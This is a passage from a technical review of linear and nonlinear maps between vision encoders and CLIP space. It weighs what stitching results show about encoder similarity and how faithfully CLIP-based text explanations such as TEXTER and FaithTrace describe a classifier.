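Gupta and colleagues' small network has a residual connection, so it learns a correction to add to its input. It can fit nonlinear relations that a matrix cannot, and in their comparison it raised the cosine similarity between mapped and target image vectors.

A better fit does not always mean a better translation. In the four-image example, adding z₁² and z₂² as inputs removes the affine map's error, but it also lets the map fit any four CLIP vectors exactly, even four assigned at random. On a large dataset, testing on held-out images would reveal such memorisation, but it would not show whether a property of the mapped features was already easy to extract from the source features or whether the mapping network computed it.

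With a nonlinear map, a text label also no longer has one fixed weight for each source feature, so the same feature can raise the label's score on one image and lower it on another. Users can't map each patch's vector separately and average the results. These losses may be acceptable to someone who only wants higher accuracy, but someone who wants to know what the source encoder represents has much less reason to use a map.

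### Kernel alignment

Gong and colleagues avoid a map between the two spaces altogether. They fine-tune CLIP's own image encoder so that it judges the similarity of two images more as DINOv2 does. Let u(x) be the vector from the encoder under training, u₀(x) the original CLIP vector and v(x) the DINOv2 vector. The loss is the average over images of

w·(k₁(u(x), u(x′)) − k₂(v(x), v(x′)))² + |u(x) − u₀(x)|²,

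where x and x′ are two different images and k₁ and k₂ are kernels, functions that measure similarity. The main version uses (γa·b + c)³ for vectors a and b, rescaled so that every vector has a similarity of 1 with itself. The first term compares only similarities, so the two spaces can have different widths and unrelated coordinates. The second keeps the new vectors close to the old ones, so that CLIP's text vectors still fit. Training a large CLIP model this way took about 30 hours on two consumer graphics cards.

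One of the paper's baselines is the linear map from DINOv2 into CLIP space that was more accurate on ImageNet than CLIP ViT-B/16. The table compares average accuracy over the eleven test sets other than ImageNet. Another baseline, "feature alignment", fine-tunes CLIP's encoder to match a linear transformation of DINOv2's features.

| CLIP model | Original CLIP | Linear map from DINOv2 | Feature alignment | Kernel alignment |
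|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 61.2 | 54.2 | 61.4 | 62.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 65.3 | 54.1 | 65.7 | 66.5 |
| ViT-L/14, larger images | 66.1 | 54.5 | 66.5 | 67.1 |

Gong and colleagues conclude that the DINOv2 and CLIP spaces differ too much for direct alignment to work well. The comparison with the linear map cannot support that conclusion, because the two methods classify with different encoders. Kernel alignment starts from CLIP's accuracy and penalizes moving away from CLIP, so it was unlikely to lose much of it. The linear map works from frozen DINOv2 features and is fitted only on ImageNet images. Its worst results are at least as likely to come from poor coverage by those images as from a nonlinear relation between the spaces.

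The individual scores are also more mixed than the averages. With ViT-B/16 as the CLIP model, the linear map beats kernel alignment by about 1 to 8 points on ImageNet, the two CIFAR sets and the drawings, the same four test sets where it beat CLIP.

Feature alignment is a fairer baseline because it fine-tunes the same encoder with the same penalty. Kernel alignment scores only 0.6 to 0.8 points higher. For ViT-B/16, nearly half of that lead comes from a two-class test on tissue images, where kernel alignment scores 54% and chance is 50%. Kernel alignment modestly improves CLIP, but it cannot replace the affine map, because DINOv2 itself still has no connection to text after the training.

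### Solving for the map without images

Moayeri and colleagues end with a proposal that needs no images at all. A supervised classifier has a weight vector v_c for each class, and CLIP has a text vector t_c for the same class name. A label's weights in the source space are Wᵀt_c, so one can look for a W that satisfies

Wᵀt_c = v_c for every class c.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes and a 512-dimensional CLIP space give 1,000 equations for the 512 unknowns in each column of W. These equations generally have no exact solution, but least squares finds the closest fit. The classifier's biases determine b in the same way, through b·t_c.

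Regression on images reproduces CLIP's scores, whereas with this approach, a well-fitted stitched classifier would reproduce the original classifier's decisions, including its mistakes. Moayeri and colleagues therefore consider the approach promising for interpretability, where faithfulness to the source model matters most.

*CAST*, a 2026 method, solves essentially this equation, but to add classes to a classifier rather than to interpret image features. The transpose of its matrix is a W of the kind proposed. Méndez and colleagues found that classifier weights and CLIP's text vectors share many nearest neighbours, which also suggests that the equation may have a useful approximate solution.

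The approach needs a classifier with named classes, so using it with DINO or a masked autoencoder requires first training a classifier on labels. With only ten classes, the equations leave most of W undetermined. Even with a thousand, they contain no information about differences within a class, so results on text about colours or textures could be as poor as they were under cross-entropy.

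## Whether a good stitch shows that two encoders are alike

Moayeri and colleagues used affine maps to link convolutional networks and transformers, trained with and without labels, to one another and to CLIP. Because the maps often preserved most of the variance and much of the accuracy, Moayeri and colleagues concluded that diverse encoders "store information in similar ways." An affine map works well whenever the target's coordinates are close to linear functions of the source's features, so a good map shows that many of the same properties can be read linearly from both encoders. Those properties can still differ greatly in prominence between the two encoders, as can the distances between the same images.

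### A perfect map between dissimilar encoders

Suppose images differ in two independent properties, shape (a) and texture (b), each with mean 0 and variance 1. One encoder outputs (0.1a, 10b) and a second outputs (10a, 0.1b). Multiplying the first coordinate by 100 and dividing the second by 100 turns the first encoder's output into the second's exactly, so R² is 1. But an image's nearest neighbours have a similar texture in the first space and a similar shape in the second.

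Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of similarity, detects the difference. For every pair of images, it takes the dot product of their centred features under each encoder, and then computes the cosine between the two lists of dot products. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, express kernel alignment through covariances. With centred features, it equals

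|S_yz|² / (|S_zz| |S_yy|),

where |S| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of S. The value is 1 when two encoders differ only by a rotation and a uniform change of scale. For the shape and texture encoders it is 2/(100 × 100), or 0.0002.

A linear map has even more freedom when an encoder's features form tight clusters. Suppose the encoder places every image close to the average for its class. An affine map can generally send K class averages to any K points if the encoder has at least K − 1 features. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, more than enough for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A map could therefore put each class on its CLIP average even if the two encoders arranged the classes in unrelated ways.

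One result from 2023 is evidence against that extreme possibility. Maps into SimCLR's space worked about as well when fitted on only a third of ImageNet's classes. A map between unrelated arrangements would have failed on the other two thirds, so the encoders must share some structure beyond a list of categories.

### Prediction in one direction

One encoder's features may linearly predict another's well even if the reverse prediction is poor, so a good stitch in one direction doesn't show that the two encoders are alike. Suppose one encoder outputs two uncorrelated features of equal variance, a and b, and another outputs only a. Predicting the second encoder's output from the first gives an R² of 1, but predicting the first from the second gives 0.5. Even when two encoders contain the same information apart from some noise, the two R² values can differ, because each weights directions in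 its own target space by their variance.

Maps into CLIP retained more accuracy than maps out of it. A good map into CLIP does not reveal how much information the source encoder captures that CLIP misses, so showing that two encoders are alike requires results in both directions.

### Matching principal components

In a stricter test, Moayeri and colleagues reduced each encoder's features to the 40 principal components with the most variance and fitted a 40 × 40 map from one encoder's components to another's. If the same properties have the same rank in both encoders, the largest weights lie near the diagonal of this matrix. They scored each row by scaling it to length 1 and summing the squared weights within five places of the diagonal. Evenly spread weights would score about 0.28 in the middle rows and 0.15 in the first.

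The match was nearly one to one among four CLIP models that OpenAI had trained, two of them convolutional networks and two transformers. Supervised ResNets also matched one another well, as did self-supervised ResNets, and the match was closest for the components with the most variance. This is better evidence of similarity than R², because it depends on how prominent each property is as well as on whether a linear function can recover it. For CLIP-type models, it also agrees with the later finding that they differ by little more than a rotation.

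Supervised vision transformers showed no such match, yet they retained accuracy best when mapped into other spaces. A stitch can therefore work very well between encoders whose main directions of variation differ. The reported scores compare encoders within a group, so they don't show whether the components of a DINO model match those of CLIP. The group of supervised ResNets also had only two members.

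### Where shared neighbours appear

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared encoders without fitting a map. For each of 1,024 Wikipedia images, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each of two networks and measured the overlap, which would be about 1% by chance. They did this for every pair of layers. The vision models were large versions of DINOv2, DINOv3 and the masked autoencoder (MAE).

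Between vision models, the overlap exceeded 0.3 in three broad blocks of layers, mostly at similar depths, and peaked at 0.538 among the later layers. Between DINOv3 and a language model that processed the captions, it peaked at only 0.143, also in later layers. Image encoders thus have far more in common with one another than with language models, but even at the best pair of layers between vision models, nearly half of an image's closest neighbours differ.

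The final layers never gave the highest overlap, and some were far below it. Linear stitching normally uses final features, so a poor map could understate how much two encoders share in earlier layers. Herbst and colleagues also found that much of the overlap between DINOv2 and the language models remained when they kept only the main principal components, with about 100 dimensions on the language side. If the same holds between image encoders, they differ most in the directions with little variance.

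### Successful stitches without shared information

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched together networks that had learned entirely different things. One ResNet-18 classified plain patches of colour, and another classified grey handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. The researchers joined the lower layers of the colour network to the upper layers of the digit network and trained the stitching layer to map each colour to a digit class. The stitched network classified the patches with 100% accuracy at every stitching point.

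They then replaced the lower network with noise. They drew one random vector for each ImageNet class, sampled points around it, and trained a stitch from these samples into a ResNet-50. When the stitch fed into the fourth residual block or a later point, accuracy was 100%, compared with 76% for the intact network on real photographs. They also stitched an ImageNet network to the last layer of a network trained on birdsong. The combined network classified photographs from ten classes with 88% accuracy, compared with 78% for the birdsong network on its own recordings.

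Smith and colleagues attribute these results to clustering. If the incoming features form well-separated groups, a linear layer can move each group to a place that the upper layers associate with a class, whatever property defined the group. Accuracy fell when they increased the scatter within the random clusters. A failed stitch doesn't prove that the encoders differ, either, since training may not have found a good map.

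These stitches were trained on labels, so they could learn mappings that a regression on features cannot. In another experiment, Smith and colleagues trained a stitch inside a single digit network so that the network classified a 7 as an 8. A regression could not learn this, because its target for a picture of a 7 is the receiving network's features for that picture. It also could not turn colour patches into digits, because the digit network's features for those patches do not form ten digit classes.

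### Layers that match others better than themselves

Task-trained stitches also fail a much simpler check, that each layer of a network should match itself better than any other layer does. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this by training stitches between the layers of a single network. With task-loss training, only 64% of layers in ResNet-18s and 24% in small vision transformers matched themselves best. Hernandez and colleagues had earlier found that stitches between distant layers of small ResNets could be surprisingly accurate.

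The reason seems to be that task-loss training moves features into regions that real images never produce but that the upper layers still map to the right label. Detectors trained on a layer's normal activations could often separate stitched activations from normal ones completely, even though the stitching layer was affine and started from a regression solution.

Regression on features passed the check for every layer, but the check is easy to pass because the identity map has zero error when a layer predicts itself. A harder test is to find the corresponding layer in a second network that differs only in its random starting weights. Regression error identified the right layer for 92.5% of ResNet layers but only 25% of transformer layers, compared with 8% for guessing. CKA did somewhat better, at 96% and 35%. The objection to out-of-distribution features therefore applies mainly to task-trained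 stitches, but a low regression error is still weak evidence that two transformer layers play the same role.

### Correlated cues can mislead a regression

In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) added pixels to CIFAR-10 images in a colour that revealed the class. A network trained on these images learned to rely on the pixels and scored barely above chance on the unmarked originals. They then used marked images to stitch its lower layers to the upper layers of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The two networks still appeared highly similar in the deep layers under every loss, including plain regression.

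A regression requires only a statistical link between the two sets of features. In the marked images, that link exists because the pixels predict the object, and photographs contain similar links. For example, a source encoder might identify camels by the surrounding sand, while CLIP identifies them by their shape. If nearly all the camels in the fitting set stand in deserts, the regression will map sand to CLIP's vector for a camel. Held-out photographs of the same kind will not reveal the mistake, but a photograph of an empty desert or of a camel in a meadow would.

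Athanasiadis and colleagues address this by fitting the stitch on synthetic images and testing it on real ones. They make each synthetic image by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the lower network produces almost the same features as it does for a real training image. If the upper network's own features for the two images differ, the fitted map will not work on real images. With this control, the apparent similarity of the pixel-reading network fell to chance.

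The control is so severe that similarity also fell, though much less, for two ordinary networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Some of the drop may reflect how each network happens to respond to noise-like images that neither would be given in practice. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they note that there is no objective standard of functional similarity to judge the results against.

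They also propose functional latent alignment, a loss that trains the stitched network to match the receiving network at each layer from the stitch to the penultimate one. Without the synthetic images, cues like the pixels also made this loss give misleading results. The loss would change little for a map into CLIP's final space, because no later layers remain to match.

### Stitching DINOv2 to SigLIP 2

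Stitches between current image encoders can work well. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined large, 24-layer versions of DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 at various depths and tested them mainly on satellite images from 62 classes. Their usual stitch was a small two-layer network applied to each token, which is more flexible than an affine map.

They compared two ways of fitting the stitch without labels. Layer feature matching is a regression onto the target's features at the stitching point. Final feature matching passes the result through the target's remaining layers and compares the final features instead. With layer matching, the error at the stitch was tiny but often grew large by the end, especially when the stitch was early. A linear probe on the final features gave the following accuracies for DINOv2 stitched into SigLIP 2:

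| Stitch after layer | 2 | 10 | 18 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer feature matching | 49.4 | 51.0 | 45.3 | 48.2 |
| Final feature matching | 51.4 | 56.1 | 55.7 | 54.7 |

Probes on the intact encoders scored 46.7% for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP 2. The two methods are the same for a map into CLIP's final space.

Mai and colleagues then trained the stitch further on labels. Accuracy rose well above that of both probes, but part of the gain could come from the stitching layer learning the task. To check, they inserted the same layer into each encoder alone and trained it the same way, a control called self-stitching.

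| Lower layers → upper layers | After layer 14 | After layer 18 | After layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → DINOv2 | 59.7 | 68.2 | 69.9 |
| SigLIP 2 → SigLIP 2 | 62.0 | 69.4 | 68.9 |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP 2 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| SigLIP 2 → DINOv2 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 72.2 |

Self-stitching accounts for most of the improvement over the probes. At layer 22, the better hybrid beats the better self-stitch by 2.3 points, or 37 of the 1,612 test images, which is slightly more than chance would readily explain. The lead is larger after layer 14. The hybrids also did better in most comparisons on species and aircraft.

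The control also shows that a failed stitch is weak evidence that two encoders differ. DINOv2 stitched to itself after layer 6 scored only 41.5%, below its own linear probe. Because the two encoders were identical, the low score must come from the training.

Mai and colleagues attribute the remaining gain to complementary strengths. If they are right, the gain is evidence that the encoders are compatible but also that they differ, because two encoders with identical information would have nothing to add to each other. Their stitches fitted to 1.1 million images unrelated to the tests are better evidence of a general correspondence. After layer 22, these stitches did about as well on satellite images as stitches fitted to satellite images, and as well or better on butterflies and moths. But each task used a new linear probe, which may have hidden some errors in the map.

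### What kernel alignment guarantees

Insulla and colleagues prove that similar representations must stitch well. Let E be the receiving model's own mean squared error on a task, and let A be the mean squared error of the best linear prediction of its features from the source features. Let κ be the most by which its upper layers can magnify a difference between two inputs. The best linear stitch then has an error of at most

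(√E + κ√A)².

If E is 0.04 and A is 0.01, the limit is 0.09 for κ = 1 but 0.49 for κ = 5. The guarantee weakens quickly when the upper layers magnify errors, which fits what Mai and colleagues found with early stitches. A is the unexplained variance, so dividing it by the total variance gives 1 − R².

Insulla and colleagues relate A to a form of kernel alignment, so encoders that agree on which images are similar will stitch well. They point out that encoders that stitch well need not agree in this way. For the shape and texture encoders, A is zero and CKA is close to zero.

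They also show that stitching sometimes reveals nothing about the receiving model. If the part of that model above the stitch is a single linear layer and the stitch is trained on the task, the lowest possible error is the one the source encoder achieves with its own linear layer. CLIP's text vectors form such a layer, so the accuracy of a map trained on class labels mostly reflects the quality of the source encoder. Late stitches in the experiments of Mai and colleagues show a similar dependence on the source. After layer 22, DINOv2 stitched into CLIP scored 71.9%, while CLIP stitched into DINOv2 scored 64.0%.

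### Controls for a claim of similarity

An R² of 0.7 between an encoder and CLIP means little without comparisons that show what a trivial resemblance would score.

An untrained encoder with the same architecture gives a lower baseline. Even random filters respond to colour, brightness and coarse layout, and a linear function of their outputs can explain some of the variance in CLIP's vectors. Only the trained encoder's improvement over the untrained encoder's score is due to what it learned. The 2023 comparison did not include an untrained encoder, although Herbst and colleagues used randomly initialised networks as a baseline for shared neighbours.

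One test for overfitting is to shuffle the pairs, so that each source vector is matched with the CLIP vector of a different image, and refit the map. With 2,048 features and 5,000 images, a least-squares fit to shuffled pairs would still reach an R² of about 0.41 on the images used for the fit. On new images, R² would be about −0.7, which is worse than always predicting the average CLIP vector. A more informative version shuffles the pairs only within each class. The map can then learn where each class lies in CLIP space but not how images within a class differ, so its R² shows how much of the original R² could be due to class clustering.

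Stitching CLIP to itself gives an upper limit on R². The exact least-squares map is the identity, which has an R² of 1, so any shortfall comes from the optimiser or the regularisation penalty. A map between two CLIP models trained from different random weights gives a more realistic limit. If that map reached an R² of only 0.75, an R² of 0.7 from DINO to CLIP would suggest that the two encoders are closely alike. If it reached 0.95, the same DINO score would mean that much of what CLIP encodes is either missing from DINO or not recoverable by a linear map.

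## Whether the text describes the source encoder or CLIP

Researchers have used affine maps into CLIP space to describe which attributes a vision model's features encode, what its class weights represent, and why it gave a picture a certain label. The features come from the source encoder, but the words and their link to the features come from CLIP. A description could therefore be accurate about the picture or about CLIP without being accurate about the source encoder.

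### Attributes and class weights in words

A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. The second step is linear, so a user can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to the predicted class's score. Training such a model usually requires images labelled for every concept. Moayeri and colleagues built one without concept labels by training a linear layer on a mapped ResNet-50's similarities to RIVAL10's 28 attributes.

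The classifier's 93.8% accuracy doesn't show that the scores measure what their names suggest. The 28 scores are linear functions of the ResNet's features, and nine such functions are enough to separate ten classes. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet separates animals and vehicles so well that 28 arbitrary directions might also have supported an accurate classifier.

The average AUROC of 0.8 for the attributes is better evidence because it compares each score with human labels, but many attributes can be predicted from the class. An encoder that recognises cars and trucks can rank pictures for "wheels" without representing wheels. Computing the AUROC separately within each class would show how much of the 0.8 depends on the attribute itself.

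Moayeri and colleagues also used the scores to compare datasets. ObjectNet consists of photographs taken in people's homes, and ImageNet classifiers do badly on it. A ResNet-50's mapped features were significantly more similar to "indoors" on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. This correctly describes the photographs, but CLIP's own image encoder could presumably have provided the same description. The result also doesn't establish that indoor settings cause the ResNet's errors.

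Moayeri and colleagues test the source model more directly by going from vectors to words, which they call concept-to-text. A classifier has one weight vector per class, and they passed each vector through the affine map as if it were an image's features. ZeroCap, an existing captioning method, used the result to steer the language model GPT-2, which completed the phrase "Image of a" with one word. Human raters looked at a collage of images from the class and judged whether the word was relevant. They accepted 95.1% of the words for a ResNet-50, 94.5% for a Swin transformer (a vision transformer that limits attention to local windows) and 92.2% for a DINO transformer.

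The procedure uses no pictures once the map is fitted, so the words can match the classes only if the classifier's weights and the map both carry class information. But the criterion is lenient, because "dog" is relevant to more than a hundred ImageNet classes and a single word covers little of what a vector with hundreds of entries could encode. The result is also close to what one would expect from the regression, since the weights for "goldfish" should point roughly towards the features of goldfish pictures, which the map sends to CLIP's vectors for goldfish. Recovering the class name confirms that the map works at the level of classes, but users already know the class name.

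### A separate map for each part of a transformer

Text could be more informative about the inside of a network, where nobody has named the parts. In a transformer, each attention head adds its output to a running total, and so does each MLP, the small network that follows the attention heads in a layer. The final features are therefore a sum of direct contributions:

z = c₀ + c₁ + … + c_N.

Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that finds these terms for many kinds of vision transformer by tracing the computation backwards from z until it reaches a non-linear step. For DeiT, DINO and DINOv2, they separated out 65 heads and MLPs in the last layers and collected everything else in c₀. The contributions are direct only, so they exclude any effect a head has through later heads that process its output.

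They then fitted a linear map fᵢ for each component. They wanted the maps to preserve the order of signal strengths within and between components, so that if |u| ≤ |v|, then |fᵢ(u)| ≤ |fⱼ(v)| for every i and j.

This condition forces every map to be a rotation or reflection followed by a common change of scale. If u and v are equally long, the condition applies in both directions, so fᵢ(u) and fⱼ(v) must be equally long too. Each map then multiplies all lengths by the same constant, so fᵢᵀfᵢ = kI, with one k for all the components.

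DeiT's features have 768 dimensions and the usual CLIP space has 512, so no map between them can satisfy the condition exactly. The method instead penalises departures from it, by minimising the average over images of

1 − cos(Σᵢ fᵢ(cᵢ), y) + λ Σᵢ |fᵢᵀfᵢ − I|,

where y is CLIP's image vector. The first term compares only the sum of the mapped contributions with CLIP. If two heads respond to the same things, many different pairs of maps give the same sum, and the penalty helps to choose between them.

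DeiT is a good test case because its own classifier provides descriptions that don't depend on CLIP. For each component, Balasubramanian and colleagues listed the ten ImageNet classes along whose weight vectors the component's output varied most. They made a second list from the mapped output and CLIP's text vectors for the same classes. The match rate, the average share of classes that appear on both lists, was 0.08 with one shared map, 0.155 with separate maps and no penalty, and 0.185 with the penalty.

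Two random lists of ten classes out of a thousand would have a match rate of 0.01, so all three results are far above chance but still very low. On average, the best method recovers fewer than two of the ten classes, and the shared map, which resembles the 2023 method, recovers fewer than one.

For example, according to DeiT's classifier, one randomly chosen component responds to household and other interiors, including wardrobes, desks, bathtubs and libraries. The list from the shared map includes a medicine cabinet and a dining table, but also a mushroom, a drumstick and a Samoyed dog. The list from the penalised maps includes a bathtub and a shoji screen, but also a snorkel and a red wolf. Exact matching is strict, since it gives no credit for "bookstore" in place of "library". Even so, someone who had only the CLIP-based list would struggle to work out what the component does.

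Part of the difficulty may be that single components have no clear role. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that many components encode the same feature, and that in the larger models a feature may be recoverable only from several components together. They therefore rank components by their importance for a feature instead of giving each a label. They also replaced the contributions of whole layers with their averages, starting with the last layer. In models trained on ImageNet, accuracy fell gradually and reached zero only after more than half of the layers had been replaced. Evidently, a component can encode a feature but contribute little to classification.

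### Information present and information used

The same distinction applies to the final features. A text label's score after mapping is a linear function of those features, fitted to approximate CLIP's score. A high score shows that the features contain something that predicts CLIP's score, but it doesn't show whether the network's own classifier uses it.

In the four-image example, the text t = (0.6, 0.8) has weights (0.9, 1.1) on the two source features. Suppose the source network's classifier scores some class by z₁ alone. The second image, with features (0, 1), has the highest text score of the four, 2.5, but a class score of 0. Its text score is high entirely because of the second feature, which the classifier does not use for this class.

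*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (December 2025) describes a case in which a classifier labelled a picture "cat", but the description that best matched the mapped features was "cushions". The picture contained cushions, and the features evidently encoded them, but they are an unlikely reason for the label.

Other descriptions name things that a picture cannot show. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) includes a photograph of an American bullfrog for which the plain map's best match was "distinctive ribbit sound". An image classifier has no access to sound, so the source encoder probably recognised a frog and CLIP's text encoder probably places these words close to frogs.

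CLIP's mistakes can enter in the same way, but only if they vary with something the source features encode, because the map receives no other input. Suppose CLIP gives huskies a high score for "snow" even when they are indoors. If the source encoder recognises huskies, its mapped features will also score highly for "snow" on those pictures, and a user might wrongly conclude that the source encoder confuses the dog with its usual background. Mistakes that CLIP makes on individual pictures, for reasons the source features do not encode, mostly average out in the regression.

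### Removing what did not affect the prediction

The December 2025 paper proposes a method called TEXTER, which tries to isolate the features behind a prediction before mapping them. It works as follows:

1. Estimate how much each feature contributed to the predicted class, and select the six that contributed most. The estimate comes from integrated gradients, which add up the class score's sensitivity to a feature as all the features grow from zero to their actual values.
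2. Generate an artificial picture, the "concept image", that activates those six features strongly.
3. Run the concept image through the source encoder and the affine map.
4. Rank about 130 candidate descriptions by their cosine similarity with the result. A language model writes 100 of them from the class name, and a vision–language model writes the other 30 after processing the original picture.

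For the cat, TEXTER returned "whisker spots". With transformers, TEXTER first uses a sparse autoencoder to separate the features into more distinct directions. A supervised vision transformer gave the original label to 99% of the concept images with this step and 11% without it.

The main evaluation favours TEXTER because it measures how well each method's descriptions match TEXTER's own concept images. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the average CLIP similarity was 0.238 for TEXTER and 0.231 for the plain map. The order reversed when the descriptions were compared with the original photographs, which the plain map starts from, with 0.311 for TEXTER and 0.317 for the plain map. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* acknowledges that such scores do not measure whether a description names the actual cause of a prediction.

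Another test in the same paper is more independent. A segmentation network located the part of the picture that matched each description. The researchers then measured the classifier's score for the class as they added those parts to a blank picture or deleted them from the original. A higher average score is better when adding parts, and a lower one is better when deleting them.

| Source encoder | Random candidates: added / deleted | Plain map: added / deleted | TEXTER: added / deleted |
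|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.469 / 0.278 | 0.476 / 0.274 | 0.508 / 0.246 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.482 / 0.300 | 0.481 / 0.308 | 0.490 / 0.280 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.508 / 0.338 | 0.498 / 0.338 | 0.549 / 0.288 |
| ViT | 0.384 / 0.292 | 0.390 / 0.292 | 0.405 / 0.270 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.432 / 0.319 | 0.447 / 0.328 | 0.470 / 0.293 |

TEXTER did best throughout, by small margins. The plain map did about as well as descriptions picked at random from the candidates, so its choices seem mostly unrelated to which parts of the picture mattered. But the test used only 100 pictures and cannot distinguish descriptions that cover the same region, such as "cat body" and "striped pattern".

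TEXTER also relies on the affine map to translate the features of artificial pictures. The map was fitted by regression on photographs, so it may not translate these features correctly.

The descriptions vary with the source encoder, which is evidence that they don't come from CLIP alone. For a goldfish, TEXTER returned "bright orange coloration" with the supervised ResNets and "glass aquarium" with a DINO transformer. Each encoder has its own map, so some of the variation may reflect differences between the fitted maps rather than the encoders. Repeating the procedure with a second CLIP model as the target would help, because descriptions that changed would be more likely to reflect CLIP.

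### Measuring a description's influence

FaithTrace, the method that Yamauchi and colleagues proposed in May 2026, works without concept images. It measures how the classifier's score for a class changes when the source features move towards a text. For a text vector t of length 1 and mapped features h, the direction in the source space that raises their cosine similarity s fastest is

v = Wᵀ(t − s·h/|h|) / |h|.

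FaithTrace scales v to length 1 and calculates the directional score, which is the rate at which the class score rises along v. If the classifier's last layer is linear, with weight vector w for the class, the directional score is w·v/|v|. A negative score means that moving towards the text makes the predicted class less likely. FaithTrace ranks the candidate descriptions by this score and returns the one with the highest score.

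The table gives the percentage of top descriptions with a negative directional score, over 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

| Source encoder | Random candidate | Plain map | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.0 | 43.8 | 30.9 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 85.5 | 39.0 | 25.4 | 3.6 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 35.4 | 29.9 | 2.3 |
| ViT | 62.1 | 42.1 | 27.4 | 0.7 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 78.7 | 48.7 | 62.5 | 4.2 |

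FaithTrace selects its descriptions by the same score that the percentages are based on, so its low percentages are not evidence that its descriptions are better. It returns a description with a negative score only when every candidate's score is negative, so the 3.6% for the ResNet-50 is the share of pictures for which none of the roughly 130 candidates had a positive score.

The figures for the plain map are more informative because it selects by similarity in CLIP space. Its 39% for the ResNet-50 is far below the 85.5% for random candidate descriptions, so this similarity has some connection with what the classifier uses. But the 85.5% is odd, because the two language models wrote those descriptions to fit the predicted class, yet moving towards most of them makes that class less likely.

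The four-image example suggests a reason. The class score is again z₁, and the first image has source features (1, 0) and mapped features (2.5, 1). The text t = (0.6, 0.8) has a positive weight of 0.9 on z₁, so increasing z₁ raises its dot product with the mapped features. Raising the cosine, however, requires turning (2.5, 1) towards (0.6, 0.8), which reduces the first CLIP coordinate relative to the second. The formula gives the direction (−0.6, 0.8) and a directional score of −0.6. An image that is already a strong example of its class can therefore move away from the class as it moves towards a text that only partly fits the class. The percentages in the table probably exaggerate how many descriptions are wrong.

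Yamauchi and colleagues also moved the features by larger steps, from 1% to 32% of the features' length. With the ResNet-50, steps towards the plain map's three best descriptions raised the classifier's confidence no more than steps towards random candidates. These results agree with the region test, but this test uses the same directions as the directional score, so it has the same weakness.

The directions still depend on CLIP because W and t define them. If the map gives "orange plumage" the wrong direction, FaithTrace measures that direction's influence and reports it as the influence of orange plumage. As a check, Yamauchi and colleagues generated pictures whose features matched the shifted ones, but they show only a few. The picture for "vibrant blue plumage" has more blue and more feather-like texture.

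A description can still be useful as a hypothesis. One classifier labelled a photograph of a jay as a little blue heron. The plain map returned "bird in motion" for the photograph, while FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat". Most training pictures of the heron show wetlands, so the background may have caused the error. Changing the background and running the classifier again would test this without using CLIP.

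### Erasing a concept and mapping back

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (May 2026) tests whether a classifier uses a concept. It erases the concept in CLIP space, maps the result back with the fitted reverse map and applies the classifier's last layer. If the prediction changes, the concept counts as necessary for that prediction.

A simple way to erase a concept is to make the smallest change to the CLIP vector that sets its dot product with that concept to zero and leaves its dot products with the other concepts unchanged. The paper searches for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal changes a prediction, and for the smallest sets that preserve a prediction when every other concept in the vocabulary is erased. For some pictures of deer, keeping only "forest" was enough to preserve the label.

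All of this depends on the maps in both directions, so the paper checks them with its linear scorers for concepts, which learn from labelled pictures and do not involve CLIP's text vectors. The table shows the score for horns on a set of pictures that appear to show horns but no wings. (The paper describes the set the other way round, which does not fit its own scores.)

| Classifier | Original features | Mapped to CLIP space and back | The same, erasing "horns" | The same, erasing "wings" |
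|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| VGG-19 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.43 |

The edits affect the right concept, since erasing "horns" lowers the horn score much more than erasing "wings", but they only weaken it. In the ResNet-18, about 65% of the horn score that remained after the mapping also remained after the erasure. A classifier that relied on horns might therefore keep its prediction, and a user would wrongly conclude that horns were not necessary.

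VGG-19, an older convolutional network, has the opposite problem. More than half of its horn score disappears before any erasure, and its score for wings rises from almost 0 to 0.33. Its 4,096 features have to pass through CLIP's 512 dimensions and back. VGG-19 also had the least plausible explanations of the three classifiers. The paper suggests that the maps may be responsible rather than the classifier's logic, but it would be impossible to tell which from the explanations alone.

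The paper reports that the maps pass all its checks, but the checks are weak. Two of them require that a score change by no more than some threshold, but the reported thresholds are just the changes that occurred, which reached 65% even excluding VGG-19. The remaining check requires only that erasing a concept lowers its score.

A set of concepts judged sufficient may also stop being sufficient when other concepts are present. For example, "forest" may be enough to preserve the label "deer" on its own but not in combination with another concept. The search tests each set with every other concept erased, on the assumption that restoring some of them would never reverse the prediction. When the researchers restored random concepts, the prediction held in 53% to 99% of cases, depending on the classifier and the pictures.

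The erasure experiments are still the right kind of test because they change the features and observe the classifier, whereas a similarity score doesn't involve the classifier. One could make them more reliable by repeating an erasure directly in the source encoder's space, along a direction learned from labelled pictures, and checking that the prediction changes in the same way. This requires labels, but only for the few concepts that an explanation depends on.

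### Describing a classifier without CLIP

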